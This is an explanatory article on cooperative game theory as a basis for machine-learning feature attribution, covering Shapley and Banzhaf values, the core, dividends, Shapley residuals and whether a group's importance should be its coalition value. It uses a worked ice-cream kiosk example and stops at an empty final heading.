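# Characteristic Functions and Solution Concepts as Definitions of Feature Importance

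## What are a characteristic function and a solution concept?

Cooperative game theory is the mathematical study of players who can form groups and make binding agreements. It covers what each group could earn and how its members might divide the earnings. Over the past two decades, it has also become a common way to explain machine learning models. A model such as a neural network turns many inputs, called features, into one output. A feature can be a column of a table, a word of a text or a pixel of an image. The calculation is too long for anyone to follow, but people who rely on the output often want to know which features drove it. Game-theoretic explanations treat the features as players.

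A characteristic function assigns a number to every possible group of players in a game, and a solution concept turns those numbers into payoffs for the individual players. Most explanations shown to users come from the solution concept and give one score per feature. Researchers disagree about whether the characteristic function or the solution concept should define the importance of a *group* of features.

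### Players, coalitions and their values

A cooperative game consists of a set N = {1, …, d} of players and a characteristic function v. Any subset S of N is a coalition, including N itself and the empty set. The function v assigns each coalition a number v(S), called the coalition value, and the value of the empty set is zero. A game with d players has 2^d coalitions, which means eight values for three players and more than a million for twenty.

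When the players are people, v(S) is what the members of S could get by working together without anyone else. *Feature Attribution*, a set of Harvard lecture notes by Acharya and de Raaij (2026), gives the example of three students who leave the same square by taxi. Alone they would pay $10, $15 and $8. The second and third can share a ride for $17, so their coalition's value is the $6 they save. A taxi for all three would cost $40 because of a long detour. Sharing it would save nothing, so the full set has a value of zero, which is allowed because the definition doesn't require larger groups to be worth more.

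For features, v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known, minus its output when none are. Machine learning papers usually call v the value function. It depends on how one hides the features outside S, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this is often the most consequential modelling choice in such explanations.

As a running example of a game, suppose a model forecasts how many crates of ice cream a kiosk will sell on a given day. Feature 1 is the temperature in Celsius, feature 2 is the same temperature in Fahrenheit, and feature 3 records whether the day is a public holiday. Today's forecast is 10 crates above the average. Either temperature feature alone accounts for 6 of them, and adding the other changes nothing. The holiday accounts for the remaining 4.

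| Coalition | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value v(S) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In this duplicate example, two features carry the same information and a third carries different information. The table is the whole characteristic function, but it does not yet specify how much credit feature 1 deserves.

### From coalition values to the Shapley value

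*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) defines a solution concept as a rule that assigns a set of payoff vectors to every game. Each vector, called an allocation, has one number per player, and the numbers add up to at most v(N). The set can contain one vector, many or none.

Lloyd Shapley proposed the best-known rule in 1953. Imagine that the players join one at a time, and that each receives the amount by which its arrival changes the coalition value. This amount is the player's marginal contribution. It depends on who is already there, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders of joining. Three features can join in six orders:

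| Order of joining | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The temperature column that comes earlier in an order gets all 6, and each of the two comes earlier in half of the orders. The Shapley values are therefore (3, 3, 4).

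Many orders lead to the same marginal contribution, because it matters only which features came before and not how they were arranged. Grouping those orders gives the usual formula for the Shapley value φ of feature i:

φ(i) = sum, over all coalitions S without i, of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

|S| is the number of features in S, and the first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S precede i. For feature 1, the sum has four terms. Feature 1 contributes 6 to the empty coalition, which has weight 1/3, and 6 to the coalition of feature 3 alone, which has weight 1/6. The terms for the two coalitions that contain feature 2 are zero. The total is 2 + 1 = 3, as in the table.

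Why average in this way and not another? The standard answer is a theorem: the Shapley value is the only rule with a single allocation per game that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to v(N), so that the rule hands out the whole value and no more. Symmetry requires equal scores for two players who make the same difference to every coalition that contains neither of them. The dummy axiom gives zero to a player who never changes any coalition's value. Additivity concerns two games with the same players: if one adds their characteristic functions together, each player's score in the combined game must be the sum of its scores in the two. (Shapley's own list, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Shapley value*, gives it, has only three items, because its first axiom does the work of both efficiency and the dummy axiom.)

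The duplicate example shows how the axioms determine the result. Its game is the sum of a temperature game, where a coalition is worth 6 if it contains feature 1 or feature 2, and a holiday game, where a coalition is worth 4 if it contains feature 3. In the temperature game, feature 3 is a dummy and gets nothing, while features 1 and 2 are symmetric and must split the 6 equally. In the holiday game, features 1 and 2 are dummies, so feature 3 gets the 4. By additivity, each feature's share of the original game is the sum of its shares in these two games, so the only possible result is (3, 3, 4).

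Acharya and de Raaij find symmetry and the dummy axiom easy to defend but additivity harder, since a reasonable way of dividing payoffs might well violate it. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025), an overview of cooperative games for model interpretation, questions more broadly how much axioms of this kind can justify. The theorem also singles out one allocation only for a given v, and does not determine which v to use.

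### How features became players

Statisticians were using the Shapley value on explanatory variables before they knew it by that name. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, trace the practice to a 1980 book by Lindeman and two co-authors, who wanted to divide the R² of a linear regression (the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains) among its variables. They gave each variable the increase in R² it brings, averaged over all orders of entering the variables. The proposal drew little attention at the time, probably because a regression with ten variables already requires 1,024 separate fits. Kruskal developed the idea of averaging over orderings in the 1980s, Stufken pointed out in 1992 that it amounts to the Shapley value, and Lipovetsky and Conklin explicitly used the language of game theory in 2001. Two computer scientists,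 Štrumbelj and Kononenko, extended the approach from a model's overall fit to a single prediction. Their 2010 paper, *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, treats the feature values of one case as players and the change in the classifier's prediction as the amount to divide. Their earlier version retrained the classifier for every subset of features; the 2010 version averages over values of the unknown features and estimates the Shapley values by sampling. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended their approach to cover a range of other techniques. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which made the Shapley value widely known in machine learning. They showed that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a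 sum of one score per feature, and that within this class only Shapley values meet three conditions. The most substantial is consistency: if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contributions stay the same or rise, its score must not fall.

### Dividends

Štrumbelj and Kononenko started from a problem with earlier general methods rather than from orders of joining. Those methods hid one feature at a time and recorded how far the prediction moved, which they thought was plainly wrong wherever features are redundant. In the expression "1 OR 1", for example, hiding either value alone leaves the result certain to be 1, so someone who tests the values one by one will conclude that neither affects the result. In the kiosk example, the same procedure would give the temperature columns zero each and the holiday 4, and the explanation would omit the 6 crates due to the weather.

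Their remedy was to break each coalition value into parts. The part that belongs to a coalition is what remains of its value after subtracting the parts of all its smaller subsets. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi; here it will be simply the dividend. Written Δ(S), it satisfies

Δ(S) = v(S) − sum of Δ(T) over all proper subsets T of S

with a dividend of zero for the empty set. One starts with single features and works upward. In the duplicate example the single features have dividends 6, 6 and 4, equal to their values. The pair 1, 2 has a value of 6, but its members already account for 12, so its dividend is 6 − 12 = −6. The negative number is the overlap between the two thermometers, which would otherwise count twice. The pair 1, 3 has a value of 10 and its members account for exactly 10, which leaves a dividend of zero, and the pair 2, 3 is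 no different. For the full set, the smaller dividends add up to 6 + 6 + 4 − 6 = 10, so nothing remains there either.

Adding up the dividends of all subsets of S gives v(S), so the same characteristic function can be written either as a list of coalition values or as a list of dividends.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko turned dividends into individual scores by dividing each coalition's dividend equally among its members, reasoning that the interaction would not exist if any one of them were missing. Features 1 and 2 each score 3, which is their own dividend of 6 plus half of their joint dividend of −6. Feature 3 scores 4, its own dividend. These are again the Shapley values, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved that equal division produces them in every game. In their "1 OR 1" example, where the result would be 1 with probability 3/4 if both values were unknown, the dividends are 1/4, 1/4 and −1/4,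 so each value receives 1/8.

Sharing the overlap equally is a choice. One could instead subtract the whole overlap from the Fahrenheit column's score, perhaps because that column was computed from the Celsius one, and report (6, 0, 4), which also adds up to 10. *Beyond Shapley Values* presents two large families of allocations that both include the Shapley value. The Weber set comes from weighting the orders of joining differently, and the Harsanyi set comes from sharing the dividends differently. Both sets also include (6, 0, 4).

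### Other solution concepts

The Banzhaf value also averages marginal contributions, but it counts every coalition without i equally. As Acharya and de Raaij point out, with many players this puts almost all the weight on medium-sized coalitions, whereas the Shapley value gives each size the same total weight. The Banzhaf value is not efficient, meaning that the players' values need not add up to the worth of the full coalition. For example, in a committee of three where any two members can pass a motion, a coalition is worth 1 if it has at least two members and 0 otherwise. Each member changes the result in two of the four coalitions of the others and so has a Banzhaf value of 1/2. The three values add up to 1.5, but the full committee is worth only 1. Under the definition of Rozemberczki and colleagues, the Banzhaf value would not count as a solution concept, though most authors are less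 strict. Instead of efficiency, the Banzhaf value has a merger property, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe in *Explaining by Removing*. If two players merge into one, the new player's Banzhaf value is the sum of the old two.

The core instead requires stability. It is the set of allocations that add up to v(N) and give every coalition, in total, at least its own value, so that no coalition would do better by leaving. The core can be empty, as it is in the duplicate example. Features 1 and 2 would each have to receive at least 6 and feature 3 at least 4, which makes 16, but v(N) is only 10. When marginal contributions never shrink as a coalition grows, the core is never empty and contains the Shapley value. Duplicate features violate this condition, because each adds 6 to the empty coalition but nothing once the other is present.

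When no allocation gives every coalition at least its value, the least core contains the allocations that minimize the largest shortfall of any coalition. If ε is the permitted shortfall, then in the duplicate example feature 1 must receive at least 6 − ε. Features 2 and 3 together must receive at least 10 − ε, which leaves at most ε for feature 1. Both conditions can hold only if ε is at least 3, and at ε = 3 the only allocation left is (3, 3, 4).

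The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, settles on one allocation where the least core leaves several. It makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on through all the coalitions. It always lies in the least core, so here it too is (3, 3, 4). (Some textbooks consider only allocations that pay each player at least its value alone. None exists in this game, for the same reason that the core is empty.)

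The Banzhaf values of the example are also (3, 3, 4). We should not expect this much agreement in general, because the only interaction in this game is between two features. In the committee, where the interaction involves all three members, the Shapley value gives each member 1/3 and the Banzhaf value gives each 1/2.

The core and related solution concepts were designed for players who can leave a coalition. The threat of leaving has no literal counterpart in a model, because features can't choose to leave. The inequality in these definitions may still help someone reading an explanation, since it compares the total importance assigned to a group of features with the group's value.

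### One prediction or overall performance

The same mathematics applies to two different questions about a model. One, local explanation, concerns a single prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate it with a simple classifier trained on the passengers of the Titanic, 32% of whom survived. The classifier gives one adult woman in third class a 67% chance of survival. Her sex raises that figure, while her class and, slightly, her age lower it. In a local explanation, a feature's score can be positive or negative, and a coalition can have a negative value.

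A global explanation concerns a model's performance over a whole dataset. The value v(S) is a measure of fit, such as R² or the reduction in average error, when only the features in S are available. Acemoglu and colleagues want this measure to start at zero and never fall when a variable is added. The Shapley values then cannot be negative, and each can be read as a share of the fit. They note that predictions generally lack this monotonic behaviour, so a SHAP score cannot be read as a share in the same way. Global and local explanations can also disagree about a feature. If a model has overfitted to a column of random noise, that column will change individual predictions and so receive local scores, but it will not improve accuracy on new data.

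In either case, the characteristic function soon has too many values to read. Covert and colleagues, who fit 26 explanation methods into one framework, describe the last step of every method as a summary of such a function, and most of the summaries give one score per feature. These scores work well enough for questions about one feature, but the kiosk owner might ask how much the Celsius temperature and the holiday matter together. Their coalition value is v(1, 3) = 10, the entire rise above average, while their Shapley values add up to 3 + 4 = 7. The importance of a group S could therefore be defined either as v(S) or as something computed from its members' shares.

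## Why can a group's importance not be read off its members' scores?

A solution concept discards most of the information in the characteristic function. With v(∅) fixed at zero, a game on d features has 2^d − 1 unconstrained coalition values, but an allocation has only d scores. Three features have seven coalition values reduced to three scores, and ten features have 1,023 reduced to ten. Because the Shapley formula is linear, ten-feature games with the same Shapley values can still differ in 1,013 independent ways.

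### Different games with the same scores

A second, additive game can have the same scores as the duplicate example. Its features have fixed weights of 3, 3 and 4, and every coalition is worth the sum of its members' weights. Each feature contributes the same amount whichever features are already present, so its Shapley value is its weight.

| Coalition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
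|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate example | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Additive twin | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 10 |

Someone who sees only the scores (3, 3, 4) can't tell whether features 1 and 3 together account for 7 crates or for 10.

Switching to another solution concept doesn't help. The Banzhaf value, the least core and the nucleolus all gave (3, 3, 4) in the duplicate example, and they give the same result for the twin. Each feature always contributes its weight there, so its Banzhaf value is that weight. The least core and the nucleolus select (3, 3, 4) because it gives every coalition exactly its value, and any other division of the 10 would give some feature less than its weight. The core is empty only in the duplicate example, so it does distinguish the two, but an empty core doesn't show that features 1 and 3 are together worth 10.

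No rule could produce three scores that add up to the right value for every group in the duplicate example. To match the pairs, the scores of features 1 and 2 must total 6, and each must total 10 with the score of feature 3. The only solution is (3, 3, 7), which adds up to 13 crates, but the forecast is only 10 above average. It also gives each temperature column 3, although either column alone accounts for 6. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions why we should expect importance to be additive when features interact.

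Actual models can also have the same scores but different group values. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) compares a model that adds up its three inputs with one that calculates x1 + 2·x2·x3. The inputs are independent and average zero. When all three equal 1, both models output 3, and every feature has a Shapley value of 1 in both. Yet features 1 and 2 together are worth 2 in the first model and only 1 in the second, because x2 has no effect on the second model's expected output until x3 is known. Although x1 and x2 have equal scores in the second model, a small increase in x2 moves its output twice as far as the same increase in x1.

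### Four answers for one group

Now suppose a game has a value of 6 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise. A model that multiplies its inputs can produce this game. If the three inputs are independent with mean zero, and their observed values are 1, 2 and 3, the output is 6, but the expected output is 0 whenever any input is unknown. Each feature therefore has a Shapley value of 2. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that in such a case every feature receives the same share of the output, regardless of its own value.

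How important are features 1 and 2 together? Four reasonable calculations give four different numbers.

| Measure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition value | v(1, 2) = 0 | How far does knowing only these two features move the output? |
| Shapley value of the merged group | (0 + 6) / 2 = 3 | What share does the group get if it counts as one player? |
| Sum of the members' Shapley values | 2 + 2 = 4 | How much credit do the two features get as separate players? |
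| Dual value | v(1, 2, 3) − v(3) = 6 | How much does hiding these two features take away? |

Merging features 1 and 2 into one group leaves two players and two orders of joining. The group adds nothing if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so it averages 3. As separate players, features 1 and 2 each get a third of the 6, for a total of 4. The model and its outputs are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from how we count the players.

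The coalition value and the dual value don't depend on a rule for dividing credit, because each compares two outputs of the model. They are also the numbers to use for practical questions. A value of 0 means that the two features are useless on their own, and a dual value of 6 means that the prediction can't do without them. (The dual value is itself a candidate for defining a group's importance.)

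In the duplicate example, all four measures give 6 for the two temperature columns, because neither column interacts with the holiday. The measures differ again for the Celsius temperature and the holiday. The coalition value is 10, and both Shapley calculations give 7. The dual value is only 4, because the Fahrenheit column still accounts for 6 crates with the other two features hidden.

A categorical variable such as education often enters a model as several columns, one per category, so the choice between merging and adding arises in ordinary data work. Analysts commonly add up the columns' Shapley values. *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (Amoukou, Brunel and Salaun, 2021) shows that this total generally differs from the Shapley value of the original variable. In a random forest that predicts income from four categorical census variables, treating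 each variable as one player instead of adding up its columns changed the ranking of the variables in 10% of 5,000 cases.

### Interactions that contain part of a group

In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025) call the mismatch between a group's score and the total of its members' scores an attribution conflict. They explain it by breaking the model's output into interactions. An AND interaction has an effect only when all its members are present. Their example is the phrase "raining cats and dogs", which loses its meaning of heavy rain if any word is missing. An OR interaction has its full effect when any member is present, as with "boring" and "disappointing" in a bad film review.

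Dividends are the AND interactions of a game. With dividends alone, the temperature part of the duplicate example needs effects of 6, 6 and −6. A single OR interaction between features 1 and 2, with an effect of 6, describes the same thing more simply. To allow for both kinds, Zheng and colleagues split the characteristic function into two parts, v_and and v_or, and define

I_and(S) = sum, over all L within S, of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v_and(L)

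I_or(S) = − sum, over all L within S, of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v_or(N without L)

Many splits are possible, so one is chosen by minimizing the sum of the absolute effects. Let I(T) be the sum of the AND and OR effects of a set T. The Shapley value of a feature is then the sum of I(T)/|T| over every T that contains it. This divides each set's effect equally among its features, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did with dividends.

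Zheng and colleagues extend this sharing to a group S. Their coalition attribution, written A(S) here, counts only interactions that contain the whole group:

A(S) = sum, over all T that contain S, of (|S| / |T|) × I(T)

An interaction among five words would therefore contribute two fifths of its effect to a group of two of them. The members' Shapley values also include shares of interactions that contain only part of the group, and their theorem identifies these shares as the conflict:

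sum of φ(i) over i in S = A(S) + sum, over all T that contain some but not all of S, of (|T ∩ S| / |T|) × I(T)

In the duplicate example, features 1 and 2 have a coalition attribution of 6 and no conflict. Features 1 and 3 have Shapley values that total 7, but their coalition attribution is zero because no interaction contains both. The whole 7 counts as conflict, with 3 coming from feature 1's half of the temperature interaction and 4 from the holiday's own effect.

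A(S) therefore measures something narrower than importance. Temperature and holiday together account for the forecast's entire difference from the average, but they score zero because the model uses them separately. In the additive twin, every group of two or more features also scores zero, even though the members' scores add up exactly to the group's value. A(S) also depends on the split between AND and OR. With dividends alone, the two temperature columns would score −6 instead of 6.

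A(S) is also not the Shapley value of the merged group. In the three-way game, features 1 and 2 have a coalition attribution of 4, equal to their members' total, so there is no conflict under the theorem. But the merged group's Shapley value is 3. If an interaction T involves k features outside the group, the merged group gets 1/(1 + k) of it, while the members' separate shares add up to |T ∩ S|/|T|. These fractions differ whenever T contains at least two members of the group and at least one outsider, even if it contains the whole group. The theorem therefore explains the conflict for A(S), but not for the four answers above.

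Zheng and colleagues also use the decomposition to test whether a model treats a group as a unit, which they call the faithfulness of the coalition. Each member's Shapley value has two parts: an equal share of A(S), and a remainder from interactions that split the group. The metric R(i) is the absolute size of the first part divided by the sum of the absolute sizes of both. Because positive and negative effects can cancel within each part, a second metric, R′(i), adds up absolute effects before taking a similar ratio. The third, Q(S), applies the idea to the whole group. With M(T) = |I_and(T)| + |I_or(T)|,

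Q(S) = [sum, over all T that contain S, of (|S| / |T|) × M(T)] / [sum, over all T that share a feature with S, of (|T ∩ S| / |T|) × M(T)]

Q is 1 for the two temperature columns and 0 for temperature and holiday. It is also 1 for features 1 and 2 in the three-way game, although their coalition value is 0.

The clearest test used artificial functions, because Zheng and colleagues knew the correct answers for them. They trained networks to reproduce 20 functions, each a weighted sum of products of binary inputs. Q averaged 0.948 for groups that the true interactions never split, 0.590 for groups that some interactions split and others contained whole, and 0.013 for groups that the interactions always split.

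They trained BERT-large and LLaMA to judge the sentiment of film reviews. The phrase "mesmerizing performances" had a Q of about 0.74 in BERT-large and 0.75 in LLaMA. The words "rivaling blair", which include only half of the film title "Blair Witch", scored 0.43 in BERT-large, still well above the split groups in the artificial test. These are individual examples. In image classifiers, regions that formed a recognizable object, such as a horse's head, scored higher than random sets of regions.

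They then applied the coalition attribution to the board game Go, using the part of the open-source program KataGo that estimates White's advantage. The program played 40 moves against itself, and professional players chose ten of the stones, five of each colour, as features. The other stones stayed on the board as background. Even ten stones require 1,024 versions of the board, because each can be present or absent. Candidate groups came from patterns the professionals recognized or from the network's strongest interactions. A positive A(S) meant that group S helped White.

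Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) had earlier wanted scores for groups in Go, according to *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, because a single interaction often involves so many stones that it applies to only one position. Several interactions can share a smaller pattern that people might learn. The researchers also found that 80–85% of the interactions had negligible effects.

Five expert Go players compared the groups found by Zheng and colleagues with their own intuition. Some groups did not match it, and the experts reported learning something from them. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the network captures regularities across many games, while people look a few moves ahead. But there is no independent list of correct groups in Go, so a surprising group could be new knowledge or an error of the method.

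### How far a game is from additive

Members' Shapley values add up to the coalition value of every group only if the game is additive. Kumar and colleagues use a quantity called the Shapley residual to measure how far each feature departs from additivity.

The coalitions form the corners of a cube, with an edge wherever one feature joins. Each edge where feature i joins is labeled with i's marginal contribution, and every other edge is labeled with zero. If feature i interacts with nothing, some game has exactly these numbers as its differences along the edges. Otherwise no game fits exactly, and least squares finds the closest one. Stern and Tettenhorst had shown that this closest game's value for the full set is feature i's Shapley value. The residual on each edge is its label minus the closest game's difference along that edge.

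For feature 1 in the duplicate example, the closest game gives 4.5 to feature 1 alone, 1.5 to feature 2 alone and 3 to both. The holiday makes no difference to it, so four edges are enough to show the calculation:

| Edge | Feature 1's contribution | Difference in the closest game | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| none → 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 → 1, 2 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| none → 2 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
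| 1 → 1, 2 | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

The closest game gives the full set 3, which is the Shapley value. To compare cases, Kumar and colleagues divide the length of the residual by the length of the vector of contributions. Here the lengths are 3 and 6, so the scaled residual is 0.5. Feature 3 has a residual of zero because the holiday always adds 4.

On each edge, the residual of a group is the sum of its members' residuals. It is zero when no features inside the group interact with features outside it, and the members' Shapley values then add up to the coalition value. The residuals of the two temperature columns cancel, so the sum of their scores, 6, is the value of the pair. Features 1 and 3 together have a nonzero residual, so the sum of their scores, 3 + 4, should not be taken as the value of the pair.

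A residual can also show that a score near zero is misleading. Kumar and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict whether an office was occupied, using the light level and the hour. The average predicted probability was 0.24. A light level of 320 alone raised it to 0.40, but once the hour was known to be 10, the same light level lowered it from 0.25 to 0.01. Light contributed +0.16 in one order and −0.24 in the other. These average to −0.04, a score that makes light look as if it hardly matters.

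Interactions can come from the data as well as from the model. Kumar and colleagues found that, in a linear model with two correlated inputs, the residual grows in proportion to the correlation if v is computed by inferring the unknown input from the known one.

Calculating residuals exactly requires the value of every coalition, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 features. Anyone who has calculated all those values could look up the value of the group in question directly. Kumar and colleagues note that people may find residuals hard to interpret, and they did not test whether residuals lead to better decisions.

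### Selecting features by their scores

People often use Shapley values to choose a small set of features to keep. In the duplicate example, someone who can keep only one feature would choose the holiday because it has the highest score, even though either temperature column is worth more on its own.

With two features to keep, the ranking happens to work, because the holiday and either temperature column are together worth 10. Suppose the model also has a fourth feature, a nearby concert, that independently adds 3.5 crates. The scores are now 4 for the holiday, 3.5 for the concert and 3 for each temperature column. The two highest-ranked features, the holiday and the concert, are together worth 7.5, which is less than the 10 that the holiday and either temperature column are still worth.

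*Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) uses simple games to argue that the Shapley axioms may work against the goals of feature selection. The duplicate example shows how. Symmetry requires the two temperature columns to have equal scores, and efficiency prevents both from receiving the full 6. If someone deletes the Fahrenheit column before calculating the scores, the Celsius column's score rises from 3 to 6 and moves ahead of the holiday's, although the column carries the same information as before. Someone selecting features would rather keep one of the two columns and drop the other.

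In the three-way game, a ranking by score overstates the value of a partial set. Each feature scores 2, but any two of them are worth nothing together. In an additive game with the same scores, any two would be worth 4. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) adds that Shapley values can give nonzero importance to irrelevant variables, which undermines their use for variable selection and therefore for scientific discovery.

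Some explanation methods search directly for the best coalition instead of ranking features. Covert and colleagues show that these methods have counterparts to the symmetry and dummy axioms, but apparently none to efficiency or additivity. Under their version of symmetry, if two features make identical marginal contributions and a best coalition contains only one of them, replacing it with the other gives an equally good coalition. The kiosk owner who wants two features can therefore keep the holiday feature and either temperature column.

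## What is the case for using the coalition value itself?

A kiosk owner who compares pairs of features and keeps the best pair uses coalition values and never needs individual scores. One could treat importance in the same way. If someone asks how important a group of features is, the characteristic function already contains a number for that group. The argument for using it has four premises:

1. The question is about a set of features.
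2. Features receive no payment, so nobody has to divide anything among them.
3. The axioms behind the Shapley value are conditions for a fair division and don't define importance.
4. The coalition value answers the question about the set directly.

The conclusion is that the importance of S should simply be v(S), without any solution concept.

### What people ask for

The first premise is often true. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that single features mean little in image data, so people who study image models often want to know the influence of a group of features. Other people do ask about one feature, as a rejected loan applicant might ask about income, but the premise covers this case too, because one feature is a set with one member. An objection that is harder to answer is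 that people who ask for an explanation may want something that neither a score nor a coalition value provides.

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Elizabeth Kumar and three co-authors consider three reasons for explaining a model. We may owe a person an explanation as a matter of dignity, the explanation may help that person get a different result, or it may let others judge whether the model's rules are acceptable. They argue that Shapley values don't naturally serve any of these purposes.

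The first motive rests on social science research about what people accept as an explanation. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Shapley values explain why the output is f(x) rather than the average output, but the average may not correspond to any real case. For example, if a model outputs only 0 or 1, nobody expects an output of 0.3, even if that is the average. Each marginal contribution is also a contrast, between a coalition with the feature and the same coalition without it. The Shapley value averages all these contrasts, whereas people pick out the few that matter to them.

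Their example is a species of beetle that grows long wings at certain temperatures if it carries either of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to explain its wings by the temperature, because the temperature was necessary and neither mutation was. We can model this as a game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains the temperature and at least one mutation, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, so the temperature ranks first but the mutations together still get a third of the credit. The coalition values do worse, since each factor alone is worth 0. The dual value matches the preferred explanation exactly, with 1 for the temperature and 0 for each mutation.

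For the second motive, the paper gives the example of a model with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, which is the maximum, so any change to x would lower it. Their Shapley value is also 2, and they might conclude from it that a higher x would help. But with a single feature the coalition value is 2 as well, so it could lead to the same mistake. Advice about what to change has to come from comparing the outputs for different inputs.

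On the third motive, Kumar and her co-authors cite studies of people at work. Kaur and colleagues found that many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP scores represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Passi and Jackson observed a company where managers called a model useful as soon as the list of important features matched their business intuitions. Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people assess whether a prediction was correct. These findings don't establish that coalition values would work better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw more of a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because of information overload, so showing users more numbers could make mistakes harder to notice.

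The critique lists several questions that data scientists might want to answer, such as whether a model relies on spurious correlations or whether including a certain feature would improve its accuracy. Coalition values answer the question about accuracy if v measures accuracy. But Kumar and her co-authors don't recommend coalition values. They ask for methods designed around specific uses and note that many of their objections also apply to other kinds of explanation.

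### Dividing without payment

Business partners who divide a profit need shares that add up to it, but the features of a model have nothing comparable to divide. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier share some of this doubt about the analogy between players and features. They find it intuitive at first, but think several core concepts of cooperative game theory may be irrelevant or misleading when applied to models.

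They nevertheless keep allocations. In their view, an allocation is a summary of the coalition values, and its essential property is efficiency. They recommend three steps:

- Choose a quantity worth explaining, such as one prediction or the variance of the model's outputs.
- Choose a characteristic function whose value for the full set equals that quantity.
- Choose an efficient allocation, so that the scores redistribute the whole quantity.

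They suspect that people like SHAP mainly because it breaks a prediction down completely, and less because of how the Shapley value averages.

The best reply to the second premise is that a division can be useful even if nobody gets paid. The scores (3, 3, 4) add up to 10 crates, so they can serve as a breakdown of a forecast that is 10 above average, whereas the values of the three single kiosk features add up to 16. But a breakdown of the forecast doesn't answer how much features 1 and 3 account for together. The premise still holds in a weaker form: nobody has to divide anything *to answer a question about a group*.

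### What the axioms justify

Il Idrissi and colleagues agree with most of the third premise. They consider the choice of v the most significant decision in the procedure, because the Shapley axioms take the characteristic function as given and no allocation can correct a bad one. Reading v(S) directly doesn't avoid this problem, because a badly chosen function also gives bad coalition values.

Some of the axioms do seem to describe importance. The dummy axiom says that a feature that never changes anything is unimportant, and symmetry says that two interchangeable features are equally important. But the coalition values of single features satisfy both axioms, and they satisfy additivity too, since one adds two games by adding their coalition values. The same is true of dual values. Both fail only efficiency: the single-feature values add up to 16, and the dual values, which are 0, 0 and 4,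 add up to 4. So these three axioms can't settle whether to prefer Shapley values. The disagreement is about efficiency, which is the axiom most plainly about dividing a total. Il Idrissi and colleagues keep efficiency and treat the other axioms as optional, while the argument for coalition values gives up efficiency and can keep the rest.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* makes a separate objection to additivity. The game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein called this axiom mathematically convenient and less innocent than the others. Without it, other rules are possible, such as giving nothing to dummy features and splitting the total equally among the rest. Each kiosk feature would then get 3⅓. For a linear model, this rule would give the same score to every feature that has an effect, whatever its coefficient. Kumar and her co-authors therefore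 accept that additivity is necessary for scores to be useful for an additive model. They object that the Shapley value is just as crude for a model that multiplies its inputs, because it splits the product equally, as in the three-way game.

In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman ask why the axioms should refer to every possible submodel, when most submodels predict badly. They also find the resulting numbers hard to interpret, because a feature that scores ten times as much as another isn't clearly ten times as important. Their objection to submodels also applies to v(S) when S is small, because a model that uses only one or two features may predict badly. It applies less to the dual value, which compares the full model with a model that lacks only the features in S.

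Axioms can also apply to importance itself. Verdinelli and Wasserman propose that a feature should score zero exactly when the best prediction doesn't depend on it, that correlation with other features shouldn't affect its score, and that its score in a linear model should be its squared coefficient. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, by Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, has only one axiom, which requires a score of zero exactly when the feature adds no information about the outcome once we know all the other features.

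The coalition value can violate this axiom, because a useless feature that is correlated with a useful one has some predictive value on its own. Importance by removal can satisfy it, but under this axiom each of the two temperature columns would count as unimportant. Reyero Lobo and his co-authors avoid this problem by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others.

### How direct is the answer?

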